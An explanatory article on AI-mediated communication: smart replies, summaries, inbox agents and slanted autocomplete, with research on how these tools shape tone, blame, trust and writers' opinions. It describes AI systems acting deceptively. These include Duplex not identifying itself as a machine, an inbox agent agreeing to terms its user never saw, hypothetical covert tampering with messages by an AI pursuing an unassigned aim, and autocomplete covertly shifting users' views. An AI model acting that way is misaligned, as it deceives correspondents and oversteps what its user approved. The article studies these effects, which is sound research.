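# AI-Mediated Communication and the Covert Alteration of Private Messages

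## How AI came to stand between correspondents

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which software modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. The term covers both a phone correcting a misspelt word and a program drafting a whole letter from a one-line instruction. The definition goes back to *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 paper by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, of Stanford and Cornell, which set out a research agenda for the field. It extended an older subject, computer-mediated communication, which covers how people deal with one another by email, text message and video call. Scholars of that subject had long accepted that the medium shapes a conversation, but they assumed that senders chose the words for their own ends and that readers knew this. Both assumptions need checking once software chooses some of the words.

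AI entered private correspondence gradually. Spelling correction, predictive text and grammar checkers were already familiar when Gmail added smart replies, which are short ready-made answers that can be sent with one tap, and autocomplete, which suggests words or sentences as the writer types. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that made an appointment by telephone, said "um" as a person might, and did not identify itself as a machine. Critics accused the company of deceiving the person at the other end. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, have since made it possible to generate longer messages that fit the conversation so far. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) treats such messages as a hybrid of human and machine expression. Hancock and colleagues noted that senders commonly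 do not disclose the AI's part, and that recipients presumably take the message for the sender's own.

By late 2026 such tools are built into the mail programs that most people already have. In January Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* put the number of Gmail users at 3 billion, though Google does not say how many of them use its AI features. That month the company began offering drafting, suggested replies and summaries of long threads for free, starting in English in the United States. In November Google (2026) began extending the summaries and a basic version of the drafting tool, Help me write, to all adults with a Workspace account, the kind that employers and schools provide. Both features are on by default, but users and administrators can turn them off.

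Many people also paste their messages into a chatbot. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and had reached one billion by late October, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Nobody has published how much of this use is correspondence. An earlier breakdown of ChatGPT use, summarised in the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, puts writing at 24 per cent of the total and about 40 per cent of messages sent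 for work. Two-thirds of the writing requests are to edit, critique or translate text the user already has. "Writing" there includes fiction and digests of articles, so the share that is sent to other people must be smaller.

### The dimensions of AI-mediated communication

Hancock and colleagues describe these systems along five dimensions, including magnitude, media type and optimisation goal. Magnitude is how much the software changes, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message. Media type is whether it works on text, sound or video. In a later lecture, *My AI must have been broken*, Naaman gives the example of audio filters that shift a speaker's accent. The optimisation goal is the effect the message should have on its reader, such as making the sender seem trustworthy, funny or dominant. One early product, Respondable, advised people on the right tone for an email to the boss.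 Another, Crystal, used a recipient's social media profile to tell the sender how that person wanted to be written to.

Autonomy is how far the software can act without the sender's supervision. The paper borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates some authority to an agent. With smart replies, the sender is the principal and keeps most of the authority, since she can pick a suggestion, edit it or ignore them all. A program that sends birthday wishes or arranges meetings by itself has much more autonomy. Role orientation is whom the software serves. Most tools in 2020 served the sender, but Hancock and colleagues expected receivers to get their own, including purported lie detectors, and pointed out that Google Translate already served both. They also considered synchronicity important, meaning whether a system acts on a live conversation or on messages that wait for a reader.

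The definition excludes conversations with Siri or Alexa because those assistants don't represent another person. It also excludes news feeds, email filters and friend suggestions, on the ground that a field covering every algorithm that touches human communication would be too large to be useful. That is a sensible limit for a discipline, but it leaves gaps for someone worried about her private messages. A filter can hide a message from its reader altogether. The phrase "on behalf of" also implies that the software works for one of the two correspondents, whereas a system that changed a message to suit its operator or an intruder would be working for neither. The broader term "intermediary" covers these cases, since it means any system between two correspondents that can change what one of them writes, what the network delivers or what the other one sees.

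### One email from draft to reading

Suppose Daniel, a joiner in Leeds, is making a table for Ana in Lisbon. They have exchanged about twenty messages about it, and Ana now asks whether he can deliver on Friday. He means to answer, "I can deliver on Friday, but only if the deposit arrives by Wednesday."

An email program can suggest replies before the user types a word. Gmail bases its suggestions on the conversation so far and imitates the user's style, so one might be "Yes, Friday works!" If the user types instead, autocomplete suggests how to continue. The user may also have asked a chatbot beforehand whether insisting on a deposit would seem rude, then written the email without its help. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) classifies this use of a chatbot as AI-guided rather than AI-mediated communication, because the person chooses the words. The advice can still influence the message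 without leaving a trace in the text.

The next stage is rewriting. Daniel asks for something friendlier and gets "I'd be delighted to deliver on Friday, provided the deposit reaches me by Wednesday." He reads it through and presses send. The wording he saw and agreed to send is the approved text. Google similarly describes each suggested reply as a draft that the user can refine "before giving it your approval". The email goes out under Daniel's name alone. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), which applies a typology by Sundar and Lee to AI agents, calls the software in such a case a co-author, while the human remains the apparent source.

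After that, Daniel can't see what happens to the message. It passes through his provider's servers and then Ana's, and any server that can read it could in principle rewrite it, unless encryption or a digital signature prevents this. Many company mail systems already openly change messages by inserting a warning banner above mail from outside. Ana's provider also decides where to put the message. Google's AI Inbox picks out important mail by signs such as how often the user writes to a person and what relationship the messages suggest. Only testers had it in January, but it was reaching paying users by October, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out AI Inbox and Gmail Live to paid users* (2026). Ranking doesn't change the words of the email, but it can mean that Ana doesn't find it until Thursday.

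Ana is more comfortable in Portuguese, so her program shows her a translation. It puts a summary above the long thread that says "Daniel will deliver the table on Friday." She reads that line and closes the program. The line is the displayed text, the wording the recipient actually reads, which may be the original, a translation or a summary. If Ana has an inbox agent, an AI system with access to her account that can read, summarise, sort, draft or send messages, it may reply for her, "Perfect, see you on Friday!" Daniel takes this as agreement to his terms, but Ana has never seen them, so no deposit arrives on Wednesday.

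(The agent's answer is an awkward case, since it has no approved text at all. What Ana approved was at most a standing instruction, something like "confirm deliveries", and one can only ask whether the answer kept to it.)

An intermediary can interfere with a message before or after it is sent. Covert influence comes before, as an unannounced push on what the sender chooses to write, though the sender still approves the result. Covert alteration comes after, when the displayed text differs from the approved text and at least one correspondent hasn't been told. A push that the user has asked for is not covert. Just Not Sorry, a Chrome extension aimed at women, flags words such as "sorry" and "I think" in their emails because they can weaken a message. Hancock and colleagues worry that it makes a brasher style the "right" one. That may well be true, but people who install it know what it is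 for. If Daniel used a chatbot to compose a convincing lie about the table, that would be neither covert influence nor covert alteration. Ana would read exactly what he approved, and he would be the one deceiving her.

Influence is also easier for the sender to detect than alteration. Daniel can, in principle, notice influence by rereading his draft and asking whether he meant it. Rereading will not reveal an alteration, because his sent folder holds the text he approved and he never sees Ana's screen. One of them would have to repeat the message to the other, preferably over a separate channel such as a phone call, and people do that only when something already seems wrong. Ana may well blame Daniel for an odd message. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Figueredo and Varnhagen in which readers blamed the writer, not the spellchecker, for spelling errors. This may not hold for newer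 tools, since an early smart-reply experiment found that people blamed their partner less for a failed conversation when AI had been involved.

### Error, bias and tampering

"Covert" describes who had notice of a change, not whether anyone intended it. The missing deposit could have had quite different causes.

The change could be a one-off error by a summariser that should have kept the condition. It could be unintended bias, a consistent lean that nobody chose. Hancock and colleagues expected such biases because the systems learn from existing human communication and are likely to reproduce and amplify its biases. They also mention early smart replies that were too cheerful ("sounds great!"). A summariser with a similar bias would keep "will deliver" and drop "only if" in message after message, whoever was writing. Or the change could be deliberate tampering, in which someone chooses it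 and intends the reader to take it for the correspondent's own words. The tamperer could be the provider, a thief with the account password or, conceivably, an AI system pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

Plain error, bias and tampering are indistinguishable in a single email, but across thousands they should be distinguishable to some extent. Plain errors should be scattered, dropping conditions that protect the customer about as often as conditions that protect the joiner. Bias shifts messages in the same direction even for users who have nothing in common. Tampering should follow somebody's interest, and so affect only certain people or subjects. But only the provider has thousands of emails to compare, and a careful tamperer could make the changes look like a well-known bias. Proof of intent will usually have to come from outside the messages, such as from an instruction to the system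 or a log of what it did.

Covert influence can have the same causes. A slanted suggestion may result from chance, the training data or a company's policy, and Daniel cannot tell which from what appears on his screen.

### A typo, a summary and a refusal

Suppose Daniel types "I am noe free on Friday" and autocorrect fixes the word as he watches. This is not an alteration, because the correction is part of the text he then approves, and Hancock and colleagues find it absurd to require that a message declare its autocorrections. Now suppose autocorrect chose "now" when he meant "not". The correction changes only one letter, but it reverses his answer. Readers care about semantic shift, a change in what a text says rather than how it says it, and the number of changed letters is a poor measure of that. If Daniel overlooks the mistake and presses send, he has approved a text with an error in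 it. If a server had made the same correction afterwards without telling him, it would have been a covert alteration, even if the server had picked the right word.

The summary that omits the deposit is also a covert alteration, though a less clear-cut one. Ana knows that she is reading a summary (Google labels its own "AI Overview"), so she knows that something is missing, and she can still read the full email. But she has not been told that the missing part was a condition, and Daniel does not know that there is a summary. The label shows that software was involved but not what it changed. The omission is most likely an error, and calling it tampering would require some evidence of a purpose.

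The refusal is a harder case. Suppose Daniel cannot deliver on Friday at all, and he taps the first suggested reply without reading it: "Friday might be tight, but I'll see what I can do!" Ana receives exactly those words, so no alteration has taken place. Daniel could have read them before sending, so it seems fair to hold him to them, much as people are held to a letter they signed unread. If the button had shown only "Decline politely" and the program had written the rest out of his sight, he would have approved only a label, and the softness would be the intermediary's doing. The suggestion he actually sent still influenced him, and did so covertly if nobody told him that the suggestions lean towards agreeable answers. He presumably knows that a machine wrote the three replies on offer, but he cannot see the blunter ones it left out.

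## Smart replies and the tone of messages

Google's engineers have explained in some detail why the blunter replies go missing. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of the feature, which ran in the app Inbox by Gmail. The engineers had found that about a quarter of email replies were no more than 20 words long, counting punctuation marks as words, and wondered whether people could send such replies with one tap. By 2016 the feature was helping with 10 per cent of replies sent from the app on a phone. Google has since replaced the system, but the paper shows where the cheerful tone came from.

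### How Inbox picked three replies

An incoming email first went through a neural network that estimated how likely the user was to answer it from a phone. The network used the words in the email and other information, such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. It was meant to filter out newsletters, emails with open-ended questions and emails on sensitive topics. The app offered replies to only about 11 per cent of messages.

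For those, a second network scored possible replies. This was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of model that reads and predicts text one word at a time, and it had learned from tens of millions of real emails and the answers to them. A reply's score was the probability of its words following one another in answer to that email:

P(reply | email) = P(first word | email) × P(second word | email, first word) × …

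and so on to the last word.

The network could choose only from a list that the engineers had compiled from sentences that many different users had sent. They sorted the sentences by intent, starting from about a hundred hand-picked groups such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and human raters checked the result. The engineers wanted to keep out bad grammar ("your the best!"), misplaced affection ("thanks hon!") and hostility ("Leave me alone"). The software also marked down replies that would suit almost any email, and skipped a reply if a higher-scoring one already expressed the same intent.

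Kannan and colleagues give the example of an email asking "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Nine of the ten highest-scoring replies were acceptances, and the other was "What time?" After the adjustment for generic replies, all ten were acceptances. The engineers suggest that people may say yes more often in emails and may refuse less directly. The second point matters because the system scores each exact wording separately. Suppose 40 per cent of people turn down such invitations, but each in their own way, mentioning the dentist or a sick child. Each refusal would then score lower than "Yes, I'll be there." Choosing the most likely sentences can therefore produce only acceptances, even when people accept only modestly more often than they refuse.

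The engineers wanted to give users "a real choice", so they added a rule. If the top two replies included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the software ran the network again on refusals alone and put the best one in third place. For the meeting, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." When the engineers switched off the features that added variety, taps on suggestions fell by about 7.5 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the suggestions people used came from third place, compared with 45 per cent from first. Users also still had only two ways of agreeing and an apology to choose from. Daniel's real answer, yes if the deposit arrives by Wednesday, is too specific to appear in a list of common sentences.

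*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a successor that still chose replies from a prepared list and still offered a refusal alongside two acceptances, or an acceptance alongside two refusals. It used numerical representations of emails and replies, and according to Google Research's *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, it could find apt answers that shared no keywords with the email. Current versions differ more fundamentally because a large language model can write a new reply, so a suggestion could now mention Daniel's deposit. But nobody can inspect a complete list of possible suggestions, and the tone may depend on an instruction the user never sees.

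The amount of text suggested also affects how people write. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites a comparison by Fu and colleagues in which suggestions for whole emails made people faster but turned them into editors. People who got suggestions one sentence at a time kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content.

### Smart replies in live conversations

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested short, ready-made replies in two randomised experiments. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of strangers had to agree on the three best changes to how the site handles unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided for each person whether to show Google's smart replies. Nobody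 knew whether their partner had them or which incoming messages were smart replies. Conversations averaged about seven minutes and 21 messages, 14.3 per cent of which were smart replies.

People who had the suggestions sent 10.2 per cent more messages per minute. The effect on their partners is harder to measure, because people who often tap "Sounds good!" may be agreeable anyway. The researchers therefore relied only on the differences in use that came from random assignment, a method called instrumental variables. They found that the more smart replies a person used, the more cooperative their partner rated them and the closer their partner felt to them. The partner's messages also became more positive, even the ones they typed themselves.

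The estimates, 15.66 points for cooperation and 21.79 for closeness, are large because they compare using no smart replies with using only smart replies. A partner who used them for 14.3 per cent of messages would gain about 2 points for cooperation, on a scale that seems to run from 7 to 49. The margin of error is also wide, ranging from about a sixth of the estimate to nearly double it.

After the conversation, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked each person how often their partner had used them. People who thought their partner had used them more often rated the partner as less cooperative and somewhat more dominant, and felt less close to the partner. This held even after the researchers controlled for how much the partner had actually used smart replies.

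Both findings can be true because people were bad at guessing who was using smart replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use explained about 5 per cent of the variation in suspicion. If Daniel taps "Sounds great!" three times and Ana doesn't notice, she has received three friendly messages and thinks well of him. Another joiner might type every word himself, but so curtly that his customer assumes he is using smart replies and thinks less of him.

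The two findings also differ in strength. The researchers randomised access to smart replies but not suspicion, so the dislike may have caused the suspicion. Someone who had just spent seven minutes with an unhelpful partner, and then learned that smart replies existed, might well decide that they explained the partner's behaviour. Still, if suspicion does make people like a sender less, both senders and the companies that offer the feature have an obvious reason to keep quiet about its use.

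In the second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues recruited 291 pairs and varied the tone of the replies they were offered. Both members of a pair got the same kind: Google's smart replies, only positive replies ("I can't agree more"), only negative replies ("No you are not") or none. A program scored the wording of the conversations from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Conversations with the negative replies scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than those with the positive replies and 0.32 lower than those with Google's. Google's replies had much the same effect as the deliberately positive set, but conversations with Google's replies were not significantly more positive than those with none.

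So there is stronger evidence that gloomy suggestions would darken a conversation than that the usual ones brighten it. The differences nearly vanished when the researchers left out the smart replies themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where messages that people had typed also became more cheerful. A smaller study does support a brightening effect. In 2020, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported on preliminary work by the doctoral student Hannah Mieczkowski, who asked 35 pairs of strangers to arrange complex shapes by text message. In half of the pairs, the person giving directions had to use Google's smart replies, and used more positive language than the direction-givers in the other half. But the effect would be smaller among people who were free to ignore the replies.

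### Who gets the blame

Smart replies can also change how people explain a conversation that went badly. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had students discuss a version of the lifeboat problem, in which two people rank nine passengers and only the top five get a seat. Each student's partner was a confederate who secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script. The confederate agreed with the student's choices in half of the conversations and kept objecting until time ran out in the other half. Some students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, a since-withdrawn messaging app with smart replies. The confederate never sent a smart reply.

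Afterwards the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages. When the conversation failed, those on WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility, and those on Allo gave 64 per cent. The students on Allo didn't take significantly more of the blame themselves, so they assigned the difference to the AI. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI almost no credit. The students on Allo also trusted their partner more, whether or not the two had agreed.

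The title refers to the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In this study, the machine was blamed in place of a person. The blame was misplaced, since the confederate was following a script and ignored every suggestion.

The design exaggerates the effect somewhat. Students on Allo could divide the blame among three parties, while those on WhatsApp had only two, and some people will assign some blame to any party listed. The two apps also differed in more than smart replies, and each of the failed conditions had only 24 students. Even a smaller effect could help someone who has been rude or evasive. The sender can say that the software wrote the message, and the recipient has no way to check and may partly believe this.

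### Messages labelled as AI-assisted

To measure the effect of suspicion itself, researchers have to control what readers believe. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked readers to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The readers then saw a text message in which John apologised for how it went, thanked them, bragged or blamed them. A randomly chosen half also saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

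The first of two studies, with 119 readers, measured how much a message gives away about its sender. Readers rated on a nine-point scale how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be. If the two ratings are w and c, the message's score is

w / (w + c)

A score near 1 means the message suggests a warm sender, a score near 0 means it suggests a cold one, and 0.5 means it suggests neither. John's apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed the apology's evidence of warmth but didn't make him look cold. His blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, though this change was not statistically significant.

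In the second study, 280 readers rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered the average rating from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. For bragging and blaming, the averages rose slightly, but not significantly. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label weakens whatever impression a message would have made, good or bad. Their evidence is solid for the warm messages. For the cold ones, it shows mainly that the label did no further harm, which doesn't establish that it weakened the bad impression.

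Readers did not judge John especially harshly for using AI. When the researchers asked why he had used it, the most common explanation was that he needed help finding the words (73 of 145 mentions). Only nine mentions were of a lack of regard for the reader. However, readers rated him as less competent, whatever kind of message he had sent. The 2026 review *Human 2.0?* attributes the dislike of AI-assisted messages more to a belief that the sender has outsourced personal effort than to AI itself. This would explain why using AI harms an apology so much, since effort is a large part of what the recipient wants from it.

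Uncertainty about whether AI wrote a message can reduce trust even when the message carries no label. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Hancock and colleagues on Airbnb host profiles. Readers trusted the profiles equally when they thought people had written all of them and when they thought all had been written with AI. But when the researchers told them the set was mixed, they lost trust in any profile that seemed formulaic or odd. Most people's inboxes now contain a similar mix, and a reader who wrongly suspects AI loses as much trust in the sender as one who is right.

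### Help with disagreements

Software that changes tone can do a lot of good, and political arguments are a fair test of it. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 and paired them with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI. At every other turn, the assistant held that person's message before it was sent and offered three new versions. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Writers accepted a new version about two-thirds of the time.

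Their partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling heard and respected. They also became more willing to respect their political opponents in general, by 2.5 points overall and by about 6 points in the conversations that ran to full length, which were fewer than half. The writers did not report a better conversation, though they too showed more respect for opponents. Neither side changed its views on gun policy any more than people without the assistant did, which is reassuring because other kinds of suggestion can shift the opinions of the people who write with them. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted the participants again nearly three months later.

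Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the assistant had changed what people were saying. They sorted the messages into topics, such as background checks and school safety, and found the same mix before and after rewriting. This shows that the assistant didn't change the subject, but not that each message kept its force, because "You'd be mad to ban these" and "I can see why you'd want a ban, but I have doubts" belong to the same topic. A phrase such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue" also adds a small claim about the writer's state of mind that the writer hadn't made before the software suggested it.

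*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* extended the idea from pairs to groups. In its experiment, 711 Americans discussed a divisive topic over four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each. Some got suggestions from the language model GPT-4o, which was instructed to reinforce their own stance, "even if it is divisive". For others, the model was instructed to "acknowledge others' points, find common ground, and use a cooperative ...". The researchers measured how far people ended up among those who agreed with them, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the conciliatory suggestions, this sorting fell by 0.135, significantly more than without AI. The suggestions that reinforced people's own views had no significant effect on it.

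People rarely changed their minds about the topic, so the difference came from whom they chose to talk to. Telling participants to be conciliatory, without writing anything for them, did not reduce this sorting. The suggestions probably worked because they were so easy to use. They made up 37 per cent of messages in the conciliatory condition and 45 per cent in the other. Participants could edit the suggestions, as in Gmail, but they sent 96.3 per cent of those they adopted unchanged. They had no control over the instructions that determined the tone.

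Another experiment shows that gentler wording is not enough if the message is no longer attributed to its author. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", whose instructions led them to prefer a different option from the seniors. Everyone believed that the seniors could reward the junior with a bonus. In every group, an AI system regularly posted its own objections to the majority view. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinions. The seniors did not know about these messages, so that the junior could disagree without being identified.

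Juniors with the private channel felt less safe speaking up than juniors in discussions without AI (an average of 3.17 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale), and more marginalised. Juniors whose AI only made objections of its own felt about as safe as they did without it, and less marginalised. Comments from the interviews may explain the difference. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior had expected the AI's backing to win their opinion more recognition and was "a little intimidated" when it didn't. Another junior complained that the paraphrase was too formal.

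There were only 12 juniors in each version, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the mechanism is plausible. The seniors felt free to dismiss an objection because they thought no colleague held it. This is also a covert alteration, though the junior had agreed to it.

### Tone and the sender's feelings

A message's tone comes partly from its writer's feelings, so readers use the tone to judge those feelings. The score from the labelling study shows what happens when software supplies the tone. Suppose warm people write a kind note 8 times out of 10 and cold people 2 times out of 10. A kind note then scores 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, which is good evidence of a warm sender. If a button offers the same note to everyone and cold people now also send it 8 times out of 10, the score falls to 0.5. Recipients who know about the button can allow for this, but others will still read the note as if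 it scored 0.8.

Khadpe and colleagues showed by accident that an AI-written message can make its sender seem warm. ChatGPT had written all the messages from John, a fictional character, including the unlabelled ones, and readers still took his unlabelled apology as a sign of warmth. Because John is fictional, the readers did not misjudge anyone, but a real sender could have earned the same rating with the same few seconds' work.

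The live experiments contain a hint of the same gap. In the first of the two by Hohenstein and colleagues, people felt closer to a partner who used more smart replies, but having smart replies available did not make people feel closer to their partners. In the gun-law conversations, the partner felt better understood, but the writer with the assistant did not. One side thus came away with a warmer view of the exchange than the other. In the group discussions without AI, people's messages became less positive as the others' opinions moved further from their own. The conciliatory suggestions removed most of that decline, so the others lost a possible sign of how much they disagreed.

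These studies don't prove that recipients were misled, because none of them compared senders' reported feelings with what recipients thought those feelings were. There are also good reasons to doubt that recipients were misled. Letters have always expressed more warmth than their writers felt, and readers don't take "Dear Sir" as a sign of affection. A sender may also feel real gratitude but express it badly, in which case the software makes the message more accurate. And writing something can change how the writer feels, as may have happened with the gun-law writers who became more respectful of their opponents.

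Whether the tone of a smart reply matters seems to depend on how the recipient uses it. An extra exclamation mark in "See you then!" doesn't mislead anyone in a way that matters, but a cheerful reply can mislead when tone is the only sign of reluctance, anger or doubt. If Daniel is tired of Ana's changes to the table but taps "No problem at all!" each time, she'll reasonably keep asking for more. He approved every word and no one altered his messages, but if he had typed a curt reply himself, she would have known to stop.

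## Slanted autocomplete and the writer's opinions

When Daniel taps "No problem at all!", he still knows that he is tired of Ana's changes. Autocomplete could have a deeper effect, because it offers words while the writer is still working out what to say. If its suggestions consistently favour one side of a question, the writer may come to share that view.

Most of the evidence comes from two papers by overlapping teams. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a single question. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) added five more topics and tested warnings.

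### Is social media good for society?

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States this question in a mock Reddit discussion. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest had an autocomplete that ran on GPT-3. When these participants paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion of about two sentences appeared letter by letter, as if someone else were typing it. They could accept it word by word, ask for a different one or carry on writing.

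The slant came from an instruction that participants could not see. Before sending the writer's text to the model, the software added a line telling the model to explain why social media is good for society or, for about half of the assisted writers, chosen at random, why it is bad. This line alone was too weak, because the model followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the latest sentence. With both in place, raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

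Separate judges labelled the sentences in the finished posts. Writers with the favourable autocomplete were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The writers' opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people with the favourable version said that social media is good for society, against 35 per cent of unaided writers. The two versions shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small effects.

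Only about 14 per cent of participants guessed that the study might concern the autocomplete's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A more serious limitation is that the study covered only one topic. The researchers also chose not to record opinions beforehand, to avoid committing people to a position. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but the researchers can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

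### Five more topics

Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another had an autocomplete, based on GPT-3.5, that favoured testing and offered about 24 words at a time. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that disguised the key question by including others on different subjects.

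In the other experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The autocomplete, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the autocomplete continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's answers before and after writing.

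Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". In the testing experiment, people with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than unaided writers, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The average would be the same if half the people moved by one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, and nobody else moved. In the four-topic experiment, people with the autocomplete also moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's side, while unaided writers did not. This is a modest change for any one person. Naaman, a co-author of both papers, is more concerned about elections, and told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip one.

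Reading the list of arguments changed opinions less than using the autocomplete did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the slanted views into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded only that the extra information did not fully explain the effect. That caution seems right, because the groups differed in other ways. The list appeared once, before the writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing and responded to the writer's latest words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar gap with chatbots. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, and one with the newer GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Nobody in that study had to write an essay,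 so arguments that respond to a person may work better than fixed ones.

Four people worked on both autocomplete papers, so the later one is not an independent confirmation. But it did get the same result with newer models and five new topics.

### Who noticed the slant

About three-quarters of the people who had the slanted autocomplete called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. The remaining quarter may include people who were undecided as well as people who found the suggestions one-sided.

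People are less likely to notice that autocomplete is slanted when they agree with it. In the 2023 experiment, 10 per cent of those who agreed with the autocomplete considered it unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. If Daniel believes that customers should always pay a deposit, suggestions that insist on deposits will seem like common sense to him, even if they leave out many good reasons for waiving one.

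Most people also denied that the autocomplete had influenced them, but this is weaker evidence of a hidden effect than it may appear. In 2023 the favourable version raised the share of people who called social media good by only ten percentage points, while 34 per cent of those who agreed with their autocomplete, and about 20 per cent of those who disagreed, said that it had inspired or changed their argument. Most of the others could therefore have been right to report no influence. People's failure to notice the slant is stronger evidence, because nearly all of them had seen slanted suggestions.

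### Warnings that made no difference

In the four-topic experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying, "Nothing helped." Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the failure of the advance warning had surprised the team, since similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

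Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found a similar result with a different kind of writing help. They asked 669 people in Britain to edit political paragraphs that an AI had written for them. Some first had to click through a notice, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraphs, or on how often they preferred the AI's version to their own.

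In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted autocomplete, and their accounts suggest why warnings fail. Many accepted suggestions they agreed with or merely didn't disagree with. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A writer warned that the autocomplete is biased will probably check its suggestions for falsehoods and find none, since problems such as fake news and harassment are real. The bias lies in the arguments the autocomplete leaves out, which a warning doesn't supply.

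Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions, while people are writing. Bhat and colleagues would move suggestions that could change a writer's direction into a sidebar, and would offer several alternatives instead of one polished sentence. Naaman has a personal habit, untested as a remedy, of writing down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help. That seems sensible, because a writer with a list of her own points can at least see which ones are missing from the suggestions.

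### How writing could change the writer's mind

Laziness may explain some of the effect, but not all of it. Accepting a suggested sentence takes less effort than composing one, and paid participants want to finish. In the 2023 experiment, the effect on what people wrote was largest among those who finished their posts in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole. Laziness also can't explain the survey answers, since ticking "yes" is no easier than ticking "no".

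The testing experiment provides better evidence on this point. Roughly 30 per cent of participants accepted no suggested text, and their opinions shifted as well. They were not a random sample, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the autocomplete accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted no suggestions were more opposed to testing than average to begin with, and comparing them with unaided writers would understate how far their opinions moved.

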